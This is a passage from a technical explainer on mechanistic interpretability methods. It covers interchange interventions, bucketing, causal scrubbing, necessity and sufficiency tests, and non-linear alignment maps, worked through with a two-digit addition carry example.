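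The neurons form groups that respond to the sum's position in a repeating cycle of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Each cycle is like a dial. On a dial with ten positions, 27 is at 7 and 64 is at 4, and adding them gives 11, which wraps around to position 1. On a dial with 100 positions, 27 plus 64 is at 91. Together the dials determine the answer, and none of them uses a carry from another. This may be why Mueller and colleagues found so little sign of a carry in the same model.

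The evidence is weaker for plain addition than for the calendar questions. Swapping a single input to a plain sum at the same point in layer 18 worked only about 60% of the time, perhaps because Llama has already begun to mix the two numbers there. The researchers also didn't trace how Llama turns 14 into February or study any other model.

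## When the explanation holds for only some inputs

Scores such as the 60% for plain addition in Llama are hard to interpret. Pîslar and colleagues ask what to make of an alignment for which 70% of swaps succeed. The high-level model might be mostly right, or it might badly misdescribe the network.

Suppose swapping the carry in a network gives the predicted answer 60% of the time. The failures might be random, which would make the carry model unreliable for every sum. Or the swaps might always work among sums of one kind and mostly fail elsewhere. The carry model would then explain that kind of sum well, and the researcher could narrow the claim to it.

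### Sorting inputs by whether their swaps work

Li and colleagues tell these cases apart with a method they call bucketing. They choose an alignment, sample inputs that the network gets right, and swap values between each pair in both directions. They link two inputs if both swaps give the predicted output.

A hypothetical network stores the carry at a site only if the tens digits add up to less than 10. For all other sums, it computes the carry elsewhere and doesn't use the site, where the activation is then the same as for a carry of 0.

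| | Sum | Answer | Carry | Value at the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27 + 64 | 91 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 18 + 11 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 35 + 48 | 83 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 58 + 67 | 125 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 71 + 56 | 127 | 0 | 0 |

Each cell in the next table gives the carry model's prediction and then the network's answer.

| Pair | First sum as base | Second sum as base | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 81, 81 | 39, 39 | Yes |
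| A and C | 91, 91 | 83, 83 | Yes |
| B and C | 39, 39 | 73, 73 | Yes |
| B and E | 29, 29 | 127, 127 | Yes |
| A and D | 91, 81 | 125, 125 | No |
| A and E | 81, 81 | 137, 127 | No |
| B and D | 39, 29 | 115, 125 | No |
| C and D | 83, 73 | 125, 125 | No |
| C and E | 73, 73 | 137, 127 | No |
| D and E | 115, 125 | 137, 127 | No |

The network matches the prediction on 12 of the 20 swaps, so the IIA is 60%. But A, B and C all link to one another, and the carry model is right on every swap among them, so they form a bucket that leaves out D and E. B also links to E, but only because neither sum has a carry, so the carry model predicts that swapping them will change nothing.

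With hundreds of inputs, finding the largest fully linked group can take too long, and a single failed swap would rule out an otherwise good group. Li and colleagues therefore accept any group with at least 98% of its possible links. They take the ten inputs with the most links and build a group from each. At each step they add the input that leaves the highest share of links in place, and they stop when any addition would take the share below 98%. The largest of these groups becomes the first bucket. They remove it and search the remaining inputs for the next one.

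The 98% threshold is strict for small groups and looser for large ones. A group of ten has 45 possible links and must have all of them. A fully linked group of 99 could add one input that links to none of the others, because it would still have 4,851 of the 4,950 possible links, which is exactly 98%. A large group may therefore contain a few inputs that the explanation doesn't cover.

If failures were random, with every swap having an independent 60% chance of working, 36% of pairs would be linked, but the links would be scattered. Among 500 such inputs, a fully linked group of 11 or more would appear less than 1% of the time. A much larger group is good evidence that the failures follow a pattern.

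The last step is to train a classifier that predicts which bucket a new input belongs to. The classifier can use labels written by the researcher or features from a sparse autoencoder. In the example, both "the tens digits add up to less than 10" and "the first number is below 50" separate A, B and C from D and E. The two rules disagree about 52 + 19, so the researcher would need to run swaps on new sums like that one to choose between them.

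### A missing variable

Li and colleagues first tried this on the GPT-2 small network they had trained to judge whether *(o1 AND o2) OR o3* is true. They deliberately started with a high-level model that had only one variable, the final answer. DAS found the answer almost perfectly at the last token, but it also found an earlier site with an IIA of about 0.78. Bucketing at the earlier site split the inputs into two groups, one where *o1 AND o2* was always false and one where it was always true.

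This is what we would expect if the site holds only *o3*. When *o1 AND o2* is false in both base and source, the answer is the same as *o3*, so swapping *o3* has the same effect as swapping the answer. When *o1 AND o2* is true in both, the answer is True whatever *o3* is. When it is true in just one, the swap gives the predicted answer only if the source's *o3* is true.

We can check this against the score. Each fact is true half the time, so *o1 AND o2* is true for a quarter of inputs. Two random inputs then fall in the same bucket with probability 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625, and half of the remaining swaps should also work. That gives an IIA of 81%, close to the 78% that Li and colleagues measured.

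The middling score therefore came from a missing variable. Li and colleagues added *o1 AND o2* to the model, and DAS located it almost perfectly at another site. They then repeated the procedure at an earlier site where the new variable scored only moderately well, which separated out *o1*. They built up the whole formula this way, starting from a single output variable.

In the bucket where *o1 AND o2* is true, the answer is always True, so swaps within it should never change the answer. The first bucket is better evidence because the answer varies within it. Li and colleagues had also designed the task, so they knew which facts to compare the buckets with. With an unfamiliar task, someone would have to work out what the inputs in each bucket have in common by looking through them.

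### Retrieving a fact from the middle of a list

The second experiment tested an explanation other researchers had proposed for entity binding, which is how a model keeps track of which things in a text belong together. The prompt contains ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as "Who filled a cup?" According to the positional explanation, the model finds the relevant statement's position in the list and retrieves the answer from that position.

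Li and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, which answered more than 98% of the questions correctly. They swapped the whole activation at the last token in layer 15. They sampled 512 prompts, and only 24% of the pairs shared a link. The well-explained bucket consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements and the last one, and excluded most questions about the fourth to ninth.

A classifier that used only the statement's position reproduced this split. Among the new prompts it assigned to the bucket, the IIA was 90%, and 81% of pairs shared a link. A classifier that used sparse autoencoder features reached 98% and 97%, so position apparently doesn't fully determine the boundary. But a classifier can raise these figures by assigning fewer prompts to the bucket, so a fair comparison requires knowing what share of prompts each one assigned to it.

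Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, had already found that the positional explanation fails in the middle of a list, by checking the positions one at a time. With 20 statements, it explained nearly all of Gemma's answers at the two ends but only about 20% in the middle. To find out what else the model was using, they designed pairs of prompts for which three explanations predict different answers. Here is a short version with four statements, each of which says what someone loves:

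| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
| Source | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

If the swap brings over a position, the model will look at the second statement in the base and answer "jam". If it brings over the name in the question, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the lexical mechanism, the model will look for Ann and answer "ale". If it brings over a pointer to the answer word itself, the reflexive mechanism, the model will find "pie" in the base and answer "pie". If the swap has no effect, the answer will stay "tea".

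In the middle of the list, the model relied much more on the lexical and reflexive mechanisms. Which one mattered more depended on word order within each statement, because the model processes text from left to right. When it reaches "Tim" in "Tim loves tea", it hasn't yet read "tea", so it can't store the drink alongside the name. It therefore can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching the names for the one that goes with tea. The reflexive mechanism dominated when the answer came first in its statement, and the lexical one when it came last.

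The reflexive result could also mean that the swap moved the source's finished answer, which is also "pie". To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used sources whose answer, such as "cod", did not appear in the base. If the swap had moved a finished answer, the model would have output "cod". It did so when they made the swap one layer later, but not at the layer they were studying, where the swap had apparently moved a pointer to a word that wasn't in the base.

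They then combined the three mechanisms in one high-level model, which gives every statement in the list a score:

*score of statement i = positional weight × height at i of a bell curve around the source's position*
*+ lexical weight, if i contains the word the source asks about*
*+ reflexive weight, if i contains the source's answer*

The bell curve is narrow at the ends of the list and wide in the middle, where the positional signal often favours a neighbouring statement. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the combined model's weights to the results of swaps in Gemma, then compared its predictions with Gemma's probabilities on held-out combinations of positions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the combined model averaged 0.95. The positional explanation alone averaged 0.44, slightly below the 0.50 for treating every statement as equally likely. It scored low because it puts all its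 probability on one statement and gets no credit for a near miss.

The 0.95 measures how closely the model's predictions match Gemma's averaged probabilities, not the share of answers it predicts correctly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues averaged those probabilities over 150 swaps for each combination of positions, which removes most of the variation between prompts. The model also has 44 fitted numbers, including a separate lexical and reflexive weight for each of the 20 positions. It is much more complex than the carry model, but it makes predictions for inputs that the positional explanation would have to leave out.

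A boundary between well-explained and poorly explained inputs that a researcher finds on short prompts may also not hold on long ones. Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the statements and found the same pattern at first. With 10,000 tokens of filler, however, the lexical mechanism had weakened, and the positional signal was almost useless in the first half of the list except for the first statement.

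### Combining models and separating circuits

In the entity-binding model, all three mechanisms contribute to every answer. Pîslar and colleagues combine high-level models more simply, by assigning each input to just one of them. For the network that adds three numbers from 1 to 10, a combined model might add *X* and *Y* first if *X* is at most 3, add *Y* and *Z* first if *X* is 4 to 6, and otherwise follow the trivial model, whose only variable is the whole sum.

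Pîslar and colleagues measure how much a combined model explains by its strength, the share of inputs that it doesn't assign to the trivial model. In this example the strength is 60%. Moving difficult inputs to the trivial model can always raise the IIA, but it lowers the strength. To find the best trade-off, they set a minimum IIA and search for the assignment that gives as many inputs as possible to the other models.

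They also trained GPT-2 small on a logic task with only 64 possible inputs. When they required an IIA of 100%, the individual causal models they compared covered half of the inputs or fewer, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. The combinations had no advantage when the required IIA was 80%, because every model then covered all the inputs.

Combining models clearly helps when the standard is high, but Pîslar and colleagues scored the assignments on the same swaps they had used to make them. The search also produces a list of inputs rather than a rule like "*X* is at most 3", and it counts only swaps between inputs assigned to the same model. A combined model would be more convincing if someone could describe each group in advance and then confirm the description on inputs the search had never used.

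Researchers who look for circuits face a similar problem. They usually estimate how much each connection contributes to the answer on each prompt, average the estimates, and keep the connections with the highest averages. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when the model doesn't use the same mechanism on every prompt. They mixed equal numbers of addition and entity-binding prompts and looked for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. A circuit scores 1 if it recovers the model's full preference for the right answer and 0 if it does no better than an empty circuit.

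| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The connections in the mixed circuit suggest that Llama doesn't use one mechanism for both tasks, though anyone who saw only the last row could conclude that it does. Of these connections, 15% were shared with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the entity-binding circuit, and 28% with both. A good score for a circuit therefore doesn't show that all the prompts use the same mechanism.

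The same thing may happen within a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example with active or passive sentences, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Across three models, the circuits worked in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. The one-way cases are ambiguous evidence of separate mechanisms. In Llama, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for sums of two, but the two-number circuit didn't work for sums of three, perhaps only because longer sums need extra steps. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence, and none of them involved addition.

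Rai and colleagues then tried to separate the mechanisms automatically by grouping prompts where similar connections seemed to matter. The grouping separated different tasks completely. For the seven pairs that had failed in both directions, it put the two variants in largely separate groups, and the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants in four of the seven, compared with two for random groups. For the other 129 pairs, the method wasn't consistently better than random grouping, so it seems to detect large differences between mechanisms but not subtle ones.

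### Checking whether an explanation reaches new inputs

An explanation that holds on held-out inputs of the same kind may not hold for a new wording or format. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used swaps to check this for individual inputs, aiming to predict whether a model would answer an unfamiliar prompt correctly. They reasoned that it probably would if it was still computing the variables it normally uses for the task.

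For example, suppose a researcher has tested the carry model on sums in the form "27 + 64 =" and now wants to know whether it also applies to "What do you get if you add 64 to 27?" They use the new question as the source and insert its carry into several of the old sums. A carry of 1 should change 18 + 11 from 29 to 39 and 40 + 52 from 92 to 102, and leave 35 + 48 at 83. If nearly all the swaps work, the network has probably computed the carry from the new wording too. If most fail, the explanation probably doesn't apply to that question.

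Huang and colleagues tried this on five tasks with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, changing the prompts in ten ways that made the model less accurate. The table shows four of these changes. Its last two columns give the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 0.50. Model confidence is the best of several scores based on output token probabilities.

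| Task | Change | Model's accuracy | Model confidence | Swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? | Lira sign instead of dollar sign | 96% to 91% | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Indirect object identification | Names from another language | 98% to 83% | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| General-knowledge multiple choice | Distracting text added | 65% to 55% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction | Longer prompts | 97% to 96% | 0.93 | 0.86 |

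Swaps gave the best predictions in eight of the ten settings. They did especially well on indirect object identification, for which researchers already had a detailed high-level model. The gain was small on the multiple-choice questions, which range from law to algebra and share little except their format. A partial explanation still helped there, but it can't have captured how the model answers questions in such different subjects.

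Sites with a higher IIA on familiar inputs generally predicted correctness better, but this stopped once the IIA was close to 100%. Some sites in early layers had a very high IIA and still predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes the values at these sites correctly whether or not its final answer is right. A site that holds the first number would probably be like this, because a network can read 27 correctly and still omit the carry.

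Predicting correctness also differs somewhat from testing an explanation, because a language model may get the right answer through a mechanism other than the one proposed, as Gemma does for statements in the middle of a list. If a swap fails on a question that the language model answers correctly, the researcher has found an input that the high-level model doesn't explain.

### Can a smaller input set rescue any explanation?

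A serious objection to bucketing is that researchers might be able to make any explanation look right if they can discard the inputs on which it fails. A site that has nothing to do with addition passes every swap between sums with the same carry, so bucketing would split all the sums into two buckets with an IIA of 100% each, one with the 55% that have no carry and the other with the 45% that do.

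Something similar may have happened in Li and colleagues' third experiment. They used multi-task DAS to look for directions in Llama 3.1 8B that encode a city's language but not its other attributes. On held-out cities, the IIA was only 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs shared a link. When they bucketed the cities, they nevertheless found one group of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of about 98%. The remaining cities formed a mixed group with a very low IIA.

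Li and colleagues conclude that the directions separate a few large language groups and don't represent language in general. But the 98% scores don't establish even this. If both cities are English-speaking, the predicted answer is English before and after the swap, so directions with no effect at all would also score well. A classifier could assign new cities to the right bucket 90% of the time, but like any probe result, this shows only that the activations contain information about the language. Swaps between cities with different languages do test whether the directions affect the answer, and most of those swaps failed.

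Geiger and colleagues (2021) also looked for the largest group of inputs in which every swap worked, but they counted a group only if at least one swap inside it was supposed to change the output. This rule would have excluded both of the useless carry buckets. But requiring only one such swap is a very weak test for a group of hundreds of inputs. It would be better to score each bucket, as with the full input set, separately on swaps that should add a carry and swaps that should remove one.

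The share of inputs in the bucket also matters, for the same reason that Pîslar and colleagues report strength. A researcher who finds perfect agreement on 3% of sums may have learned something about how the network computes those sums, but has not explained how it adds in general.

Researchers can also choose the boundary from one set of inputs and test it on another. If the rule is "the tens digits add up to less than 10", anyone can generate new sums that fit it and run new swaps. A boundary that is only a list of successful inputs can't be tested this way, because it implies nothing about other inputs. A classifier trained on a network's internal features can be tested on new inputs, but it may not give readers a description of which ones the explanation covers. Random groups of the same sizes, like those that Rai and colleagues used, show how much structure would appear by chance.

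With these precautions, a researcher can legitimately narrow the input set to correct a claim that was too broad. Narrowing is even easier to justify if the researcher can also explain the remaining inputs, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did for the middle of the list. The positional explanation still held for the two ends, and the inputs it couldn't explain led to two further mechanisms with their own testable predictions.

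To apply this to the carry in Llama, a researcher could draw 500 sums and run all 249,500 swaps between different ones. A large bucket containing sums both with and without a carry would support a narrower version of the carry model, provided that the bucket's boundary also held for new sums. Buckets that only separated sums with a carry from sums without one would not be evidence that the site holds the carry.

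## What a swap shows about necessity and sufficiency

Swaps alone don't establish that the network needs a particular site in order to carry, or that it uses only that site, even if swapping the carry there works on every kind of sum in the input set.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call a part of a network necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when someone removes the part. They call it sufficient if the behaviour still occurs when only that part is active. They measure both over a stated set of prompts:

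*necessity = 1 − (performance with the part removed / normal performance)*

*sufficiency = performance with everything else replaced / normal performance*

Researchers remove, or ablate, a part by overwriting its activations with zeros, their average over many inputs, or their values on a random input.

Removing the 28 neurons that write the sum in layer 18 of Llama lowers accuracy from 95% to 24%, which gives a necessity of 75%. Keeping them but removing the rest of the block leaves accuracy at 86%, which gives a sufficiency of 91%. But Llama's other layers were running normally, so the 28 neurons are nearly sufficient for that block's contribution to addition, not for addition as a whole.

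Both scores also depend on the input set. Suppose removing a certain site stops a network from carrying but leaves the rest of its addition correct. The site's necessity is then 100% on sums with a carry, 0% on sums without one, and 45% on all 8,100 sums.

### What a successful swap establishes

Suppose the site's value from 18 + 11, where the carry is 0, is swapped into the run on 27 + 64, where the carry is 1. If the answer changes from 91 to 81, the swap shows that the site can pass the carry's value on to the output, given the rest of the run on 27 + 64.

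Barez and colleagues list interchange interventions as a test of sufficiency, but a swap tests a weaker kind of sufficiency than their score measures. The score requires replacing everything outside the part being tested, while a swap replaces only the part itself, so any other parts that help produce the answer continue to do so.

A swap also can't show whether the network needs the site, because it always puts in a value that the network produces in normal use. The researcher never sees what the network does without such a value.

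### Two copies of the carry

Suppose a network computes the carry twice and stores it as 1 or 0 at two sites, A and B. A later layer adds the carry to the tens digits if at least one site holds 1. Each sum in the table is the source for the other, so the carry model predicts 81 for the first and 39 for the second after a swap.

| Intervention | 27 + 64 (normally 91) | 18 + 11 (normally 29) |
|---|---|---|
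| Swap A | 91 | 39 |
| Swap B | 91 | 39 |
| Swap both | 81 | 39 |
| Set A to 0 | 91 | 29 |
| Set B to 0 | 91 | 29 |
| Set both to 0 | 81 | 29 |

The network stores two copies of the carry, A and B, and carries if either is 1. Swapping a 1 into A changes 29 to 39, as predicted, so a 1 in A is sufficient for a carry. Setting A to 0 changes neither sum's answer, so A isn't necessary while B works. The network also gets every sum right with B held at 0, so it needs neither copy as long as the other one works.

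Site A has an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 75% on random pairs. It fails only when the base has a carry and the source doesn't, so a researcher who tested only swaps that add a carry would report 100%. Removing sites only one at a time would lead a researcher to leave both copies out of the explanation.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates the problem with a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's rock or without Billy's, so neither rock seems to have caused the break. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

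Mueller recommends activating a part when it is inactive as well as removing it when it is active. In the OR network, putting a 1 into A during 18 + 11 shows that A can affect the carry, which removing A did not show. If the later layer instead carries only when A *and* B are 1, removing A has an effect, but putting a 1 into A alone does not. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) describes a 24-component network with three pairs of each kind built in, so that researchers know in advance which parts are redundant.

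In a trained network, nobody knows which components to test together. A network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which adds components to a group one at a time. This could miss both copies in the OR network, because removing either one alone has no effect.

It isn't clear how often simultaneous overdetermination happens in practice. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model. When several components contribute to the same answer, their effects often add up, so removing any one of them makes a measurable difference.

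### When another part takes over

Later components may also compensate for a removed part. Suppose A stores the carry as 1 and its absence as −1, and the later layer uses B only if A is 0. Swapping A then has the predicted effect on every pair, so its IIA is 100%. But if we set A to 0, the later layer uses B instead and every answer stays correct. We would conclude from the removal that A has nothing to do with the carry, although A alone determines it in normal use.

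Mueller uses the term preemption for cases where one cause produces an effect that a backup cause would otherwise have produced. For example, Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's rock would have broken a moment later. Language models also contain such backups. In GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification, backup heads take over when researchers remove the heads that normally supply the name.

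Preemption is easier to investigate than overdetermination, because a researcher can remove the part they have found and look for others that now matter. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) describes a standard of completeness that counts a parameter as relevant if changing it affects the behaviour in at least one ablated version of the model. By that standard, B is relevant even though it does nothing in normal use.

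The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the activations. In the OR network, setting A to 0 leaves every answer correct. If we instead give A the value it takes on a random sum, it will sometimes be 1 when the current sum has no carry, and about 25% of answers will be wrong. Setting A to 0 tests whether the network can answer correctly without A, while using values from random sums tests whether its answers depend on A matching the current sum.

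In real models, which components are removed may matter more than whether zeros or averages replace their activations. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared two methods of ranking a language model's components, EAP-IG and RelP, and removed the top 10%. With EAP-IG, the average necessity was 0.59 when using averages and 0.56 when using zeros. With RelP, it was only 0.14 and 0.11, so the models mostly worked without the components RelP ranked highest.

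### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Causal Scrubbing*, a method that also tests what an explanation leaves out. The researcher states a hypothesis about which parts of the network matter and what each represents. The method then replaces as much of the network's activity as the hypothesis allows and checks whether the network still performs as well on average.

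For the carry, a test on 27 + 64 might go like this:

1. Fill the carry site from another sum with a carry, such as 38 + 15.
2. Fill the part that holds the last digit from a sum ending in 1, such as 40 + 51.
3. Fill the part that holds the sum of the tens digits from a sum where they also add up to 8, such as 32 + 50.
4. Fill everything that the hypothesis calls irrelevant from a random sum, such as 73 + 22.

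If the hypothesis is right, the answer should still be 91. The full method works backwards from the output and makes the same kind of replacement for whatever each part is supposed to depend on.

If the researcher forgot to list the part that holds the last digit, scrubbing would fill it from a random sum, and the last digit would be right only 10% of the time. An ordinary swap of the carry would leave that part alone, so it could still succeed on every pair. Scrubbing would also reveal a missing copy in the OR network. If the hypothesis listed only A, scrubbing would fill B from a random sum, and about 25% of answers would be wrong.

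Redwood Research also preferred to replace a part's activations with those from other inputs, rather than with zeros or averages. They argue that the claim being tested is that the part contains no information relevant to the task, not that the network would work without it.

They first tried scrubbing on a small network that judges whether brackets in a sequence are balanced. On their scale, 100% is the network's normal performance and 0% is its performance with shuffled labels. An explanation that combined three claims about the network recovered 72%, while two less specific versions recovered 84% and 88%.

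They also tested an explanation of induction, in which a language model that has seen one word followed by another predicts the second when the first appears again. The simple explanation recovered only 35% of a two-layer model's performance. After they added several pathways, it recovered 86%.

### How scrubbing differs from an interchange intervention

Erik Jenner and colleagues compared the two methods on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Both methods replace activations with activations from other inputs, but scrubbing makes only replacements that leave the hypothesis's values unchanged, so it never requires predicting a new answer such as 81.

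| | Interchange intervention | Causal scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| Listed variable | Can take a new value | Keeps its value, but the activations come from another input |
| Parts not listed | Stay as they were on the base | Come from a random input |
| Comparison | Output against the high-level model's prediction | Average performance against normal performance |

Because of the first row, a hypothesis can pass scrubbing even if it lists too much. Suppose an explanation wrongly lists a useless site as a second store of the carry. Scrubbing replaces the site's value with one from another sum with the same carry, so the answer stays correct. An interchange intervention would expose the mistake once it used a sum with a different carry. Jenner and colleagues give an extreme case, the hypothesis that every part of the network and all the information in it matter. It passes because it leaves nothing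 for scrubbing to replace.

Scrubbing is stricter when a site feeds two later parts. An interchange intervention gives both parts the same new value, while scrubbing can give each one a value from a different input. Scrubbing can therefore produce combinations that a swap can't, but the number of computations it needs can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

Both methods check only the output, not the intermediate variables directly. An explanation could therefore pass even if it included steps that never affect the answer. For this reason, Jenner and colleagues point out, an IIA of 100% doesn't prove that a high-level model with several intermediate variables is a valid abstraction. There is a proof that it's enough for models with only one intermediate variable, which would cover the carry model.

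A commenter who had worked with scrubbing replied that it did not need the restriction to unchanged values, but that nobody had yet written up a version without it. Jenner was also unsure how strict a test should be. If a network contains two identical mechanisms and we care only about its behaviour on ordinary inputs, it isn't obvious that an explanation has to mention both.

### Criticism of scrubbing, and the replies

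Later work tried scrubbing on small, hand-made computations whose workings were known. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* used one that added four digits in a fixed order, and tested each of the 24 possible orders as a hypothesis. The error was zero for the correct order and generally grew as more of the hypothesized steps were wrong.

But the same post found that scrubbing can accept a false hypothesis when improvements on some inputs cancel out losses on others. Suppose a network carries correctly but adds 20 to every answer, and someone claims that it ignores the carry. Scrubbing fills the carry site from random sums. About a quarter of the answers rise by 10, a quarter fall by 10, and the rest stay the same. The average error stays at 20, so the false claim gets a perfect score. Such cancellation mostly happens when the network performs poorly to begin with.

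One reply suggested comparing the errors on each input before averaging, which would work here because about half of the individual errors change by 10. Another suggestion was to look for the most damaging replacements that the hypothesis permits instead of making random ones. A third commenter proposed comparing the network's full output distributions, but this would count against an explanation that failed to reproduce random noise. One of scrubbing's developers also regretted presenting it as a test of hypotheses, and now preferred to describe it as a way to work out a strong prediction from a hypothesis, which researchers can then compare with what the network does.

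The scores were hard to interpret. A few months after publication, Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, wrote that he didn't really know what a score such as 50% meant. The explanation might be mostly right with minor factors missing, or too incomplete to be useful. He later said that the poor scores had helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research, though he still thought scrubbing was the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers. Another commenter was more positive, having found that a published explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic held up well under scrubbing.

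### Wording a claim to match the test

*ApproxBrain* (2026), a study of networks based on maps of brain wiring, treats sufficiency as a property of a whole combination that includes the model, the task, the intervention and the measure of success. It also distinguishes between holding a neuron at zero, blocking its outgoing connections and deleting it, since these can have different consequences. The same care is useful when describing results about the carry:

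| Test | Claim it can support |
|---|---|
| Swap the carry between sums | On these sums, the answer follows the carry at this site when the rest of the run comes from the base. |
| Set the site to zero | Setting this site to zero reduces accuracy on sums with a carry by this amount. |
| Replace everything outside the listed parts with activations from random sums | The listed parts are enough to give this accuracy on these sums. |

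None of these tests alone supports the claim that the network "adds by carrying". If the explanation works only for some groups of sums, the claim should also specify those groups.

For the OR network, a researcher who had run all the interventions in the first table on every sum could write: "On sums of two numbers from 10 to 99, a 1 at either site is enough to make the network carry. Setting one site to 0 changes no answers, but setting both to 0 makes the network wrong on all 3,645 sums with a carry."

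## How a high score can mislead

An alignment can give the predicted answer on almost every pair of inputs, including new ones, and still misdescribe the network. One reason is that the score depends on both the network and the alignment map, the function that re-expresses the activations at a site so that researchers can swap one variable. In distributed alignment search (DAS), this map is a learned rotation. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation, and in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function.

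### Maps that can align anything

They proved that some such map will make any network match any algorithm for its task on every interchange intervention, provided that five assumptions hold:

1. Someone could list the possible inputs one by one, as is true of texts.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
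4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order of layers, to hold each of the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions realistic for language models, but they acknowledge that two inputs may sometimes lead to the same activations and that a model may be unable to produce some outputs.

The carry example shows roughly why the theorem holds. A network that adds without using a carry still produces different activations for each sum, so a complicated enough map can identify the sum from them, write its carry into one new coordinate, and put everything else about the sum into the others. Swapping the carry from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 then combines "carry 0" with "27 + 64". No real input produces this combination, because 27 + 64 always has a carry, so the map can translate it back into whatever activations make the network answer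 81. If the map does the same for every combination, the IIA is 100%, even though the map computed the answers and the network only output them.

A rotation has much less freedom because it applies the same simple transformation to the activations of every sum. Sutter and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't apply to linear maps, including rotations.

They also describe their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. The map it constructs requires complete information about the network and its activations, and training is not guaranteed to find such a map from a limited number of examples. So they tried training small reversible neural networks to serve as maps.

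They first used the task on which Geiger and colleagues had originally tried DAS, comparing two pairs of objects. With rotations, the IIA fell substantially in the network's third layer, so a researcher would conclude that the results of the comparisons are easier to find in the earlier layers. With the non-linear map, the IIA was close to 100% in all three layers. The most complex maps even scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

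For one algorithm, whose only variable was the identity of the first object, IIA stayed at about 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small, since further tests suggested that the activations contained this information. According to the theorem, a suitable map exists, but a researcher may still fail to find it.

The second test used indirect object identification in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The high-level model had one variable, whether the giver was named first or second. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. But the non-linear map reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size, including the sizes that did not learn the task when trained. The untrained models didn't even meet the theorem's assumption that the network solves the task.

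Sutter and colleagues then followed the largest model through training. The model began to get the answers right at around step 3,000. With the most complex map, the IIA was nearly perfect throughout training, even before then. With a rotation, the IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

A simple check is to run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights. If the resulting map scores as well as the original, the score is weak evidence of what the trained network has learned.

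Held-out inputs provide another check, but they have to differ enough from the training inputs. Sutter and colleagues' maps worked on new prompts that reused names from training, but the IIA was low when the training and test prompts had no names in common. For addition, it would be safer to hold out numbers as well as sums. For example, a researcher could train the map on sums that never contain 27 or 18 and test it on sums that do.

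### Making the map part of the claim

One reply to the theorem is that a hypothesis about a network should include a limit on the map. "Llama has a carry at layer 15" is incomplete, because some map will probably make it true. The theorem doesn't apply to the more specific claim that one direction at layer 15 holds the carry, which could turn out to be false.

Sutter and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, that researchers learn nothing from causal abstraction without an assumption about how networks encode information. They suggest restricting the map to linear functions if there is reason to think that a network encodes a variable linearly.

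The reply seems right, but it leaves open which limit to choose. When a researcher can't find the carry in Llama with a rotation, the obvious next step is to try a more flexible map. If that works, they have to decide whether the map found a carry or constructed one, and there is no agreed level of complexity beyond which maps can't be trusted. Sutter and colleagues' title refers to this dilemma.

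Researchers had the same argument about probes, because a powerful probe may learn to compute the information it is supposed to read. In response, some tested whether a probe could also learn arbitrary labels, and others reported a probe's accuracy alongside its complexity. According to Sutter and colleagues, the field never settled the argument.

The scores alone can't establish how networks encode information either. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to trust the rotation more because its IIA followed the Pythia model's accuracy, but they say they couldn't justify this formally. The rotation's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a rotation may learn part of the task.

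A researcher can choose the type of map before seeing any results and report its score alongside scores for simpler and more complex maps. A high score is least trustworthy when it appears only with the most complex map. For the carry, the researcher would report the IIA for single neurons, a rotation and a non-linear map, each on both the trained network and a random one.

### When several explanations get a perfect score

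More than one explanation can pass even when the map is restricted. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation.

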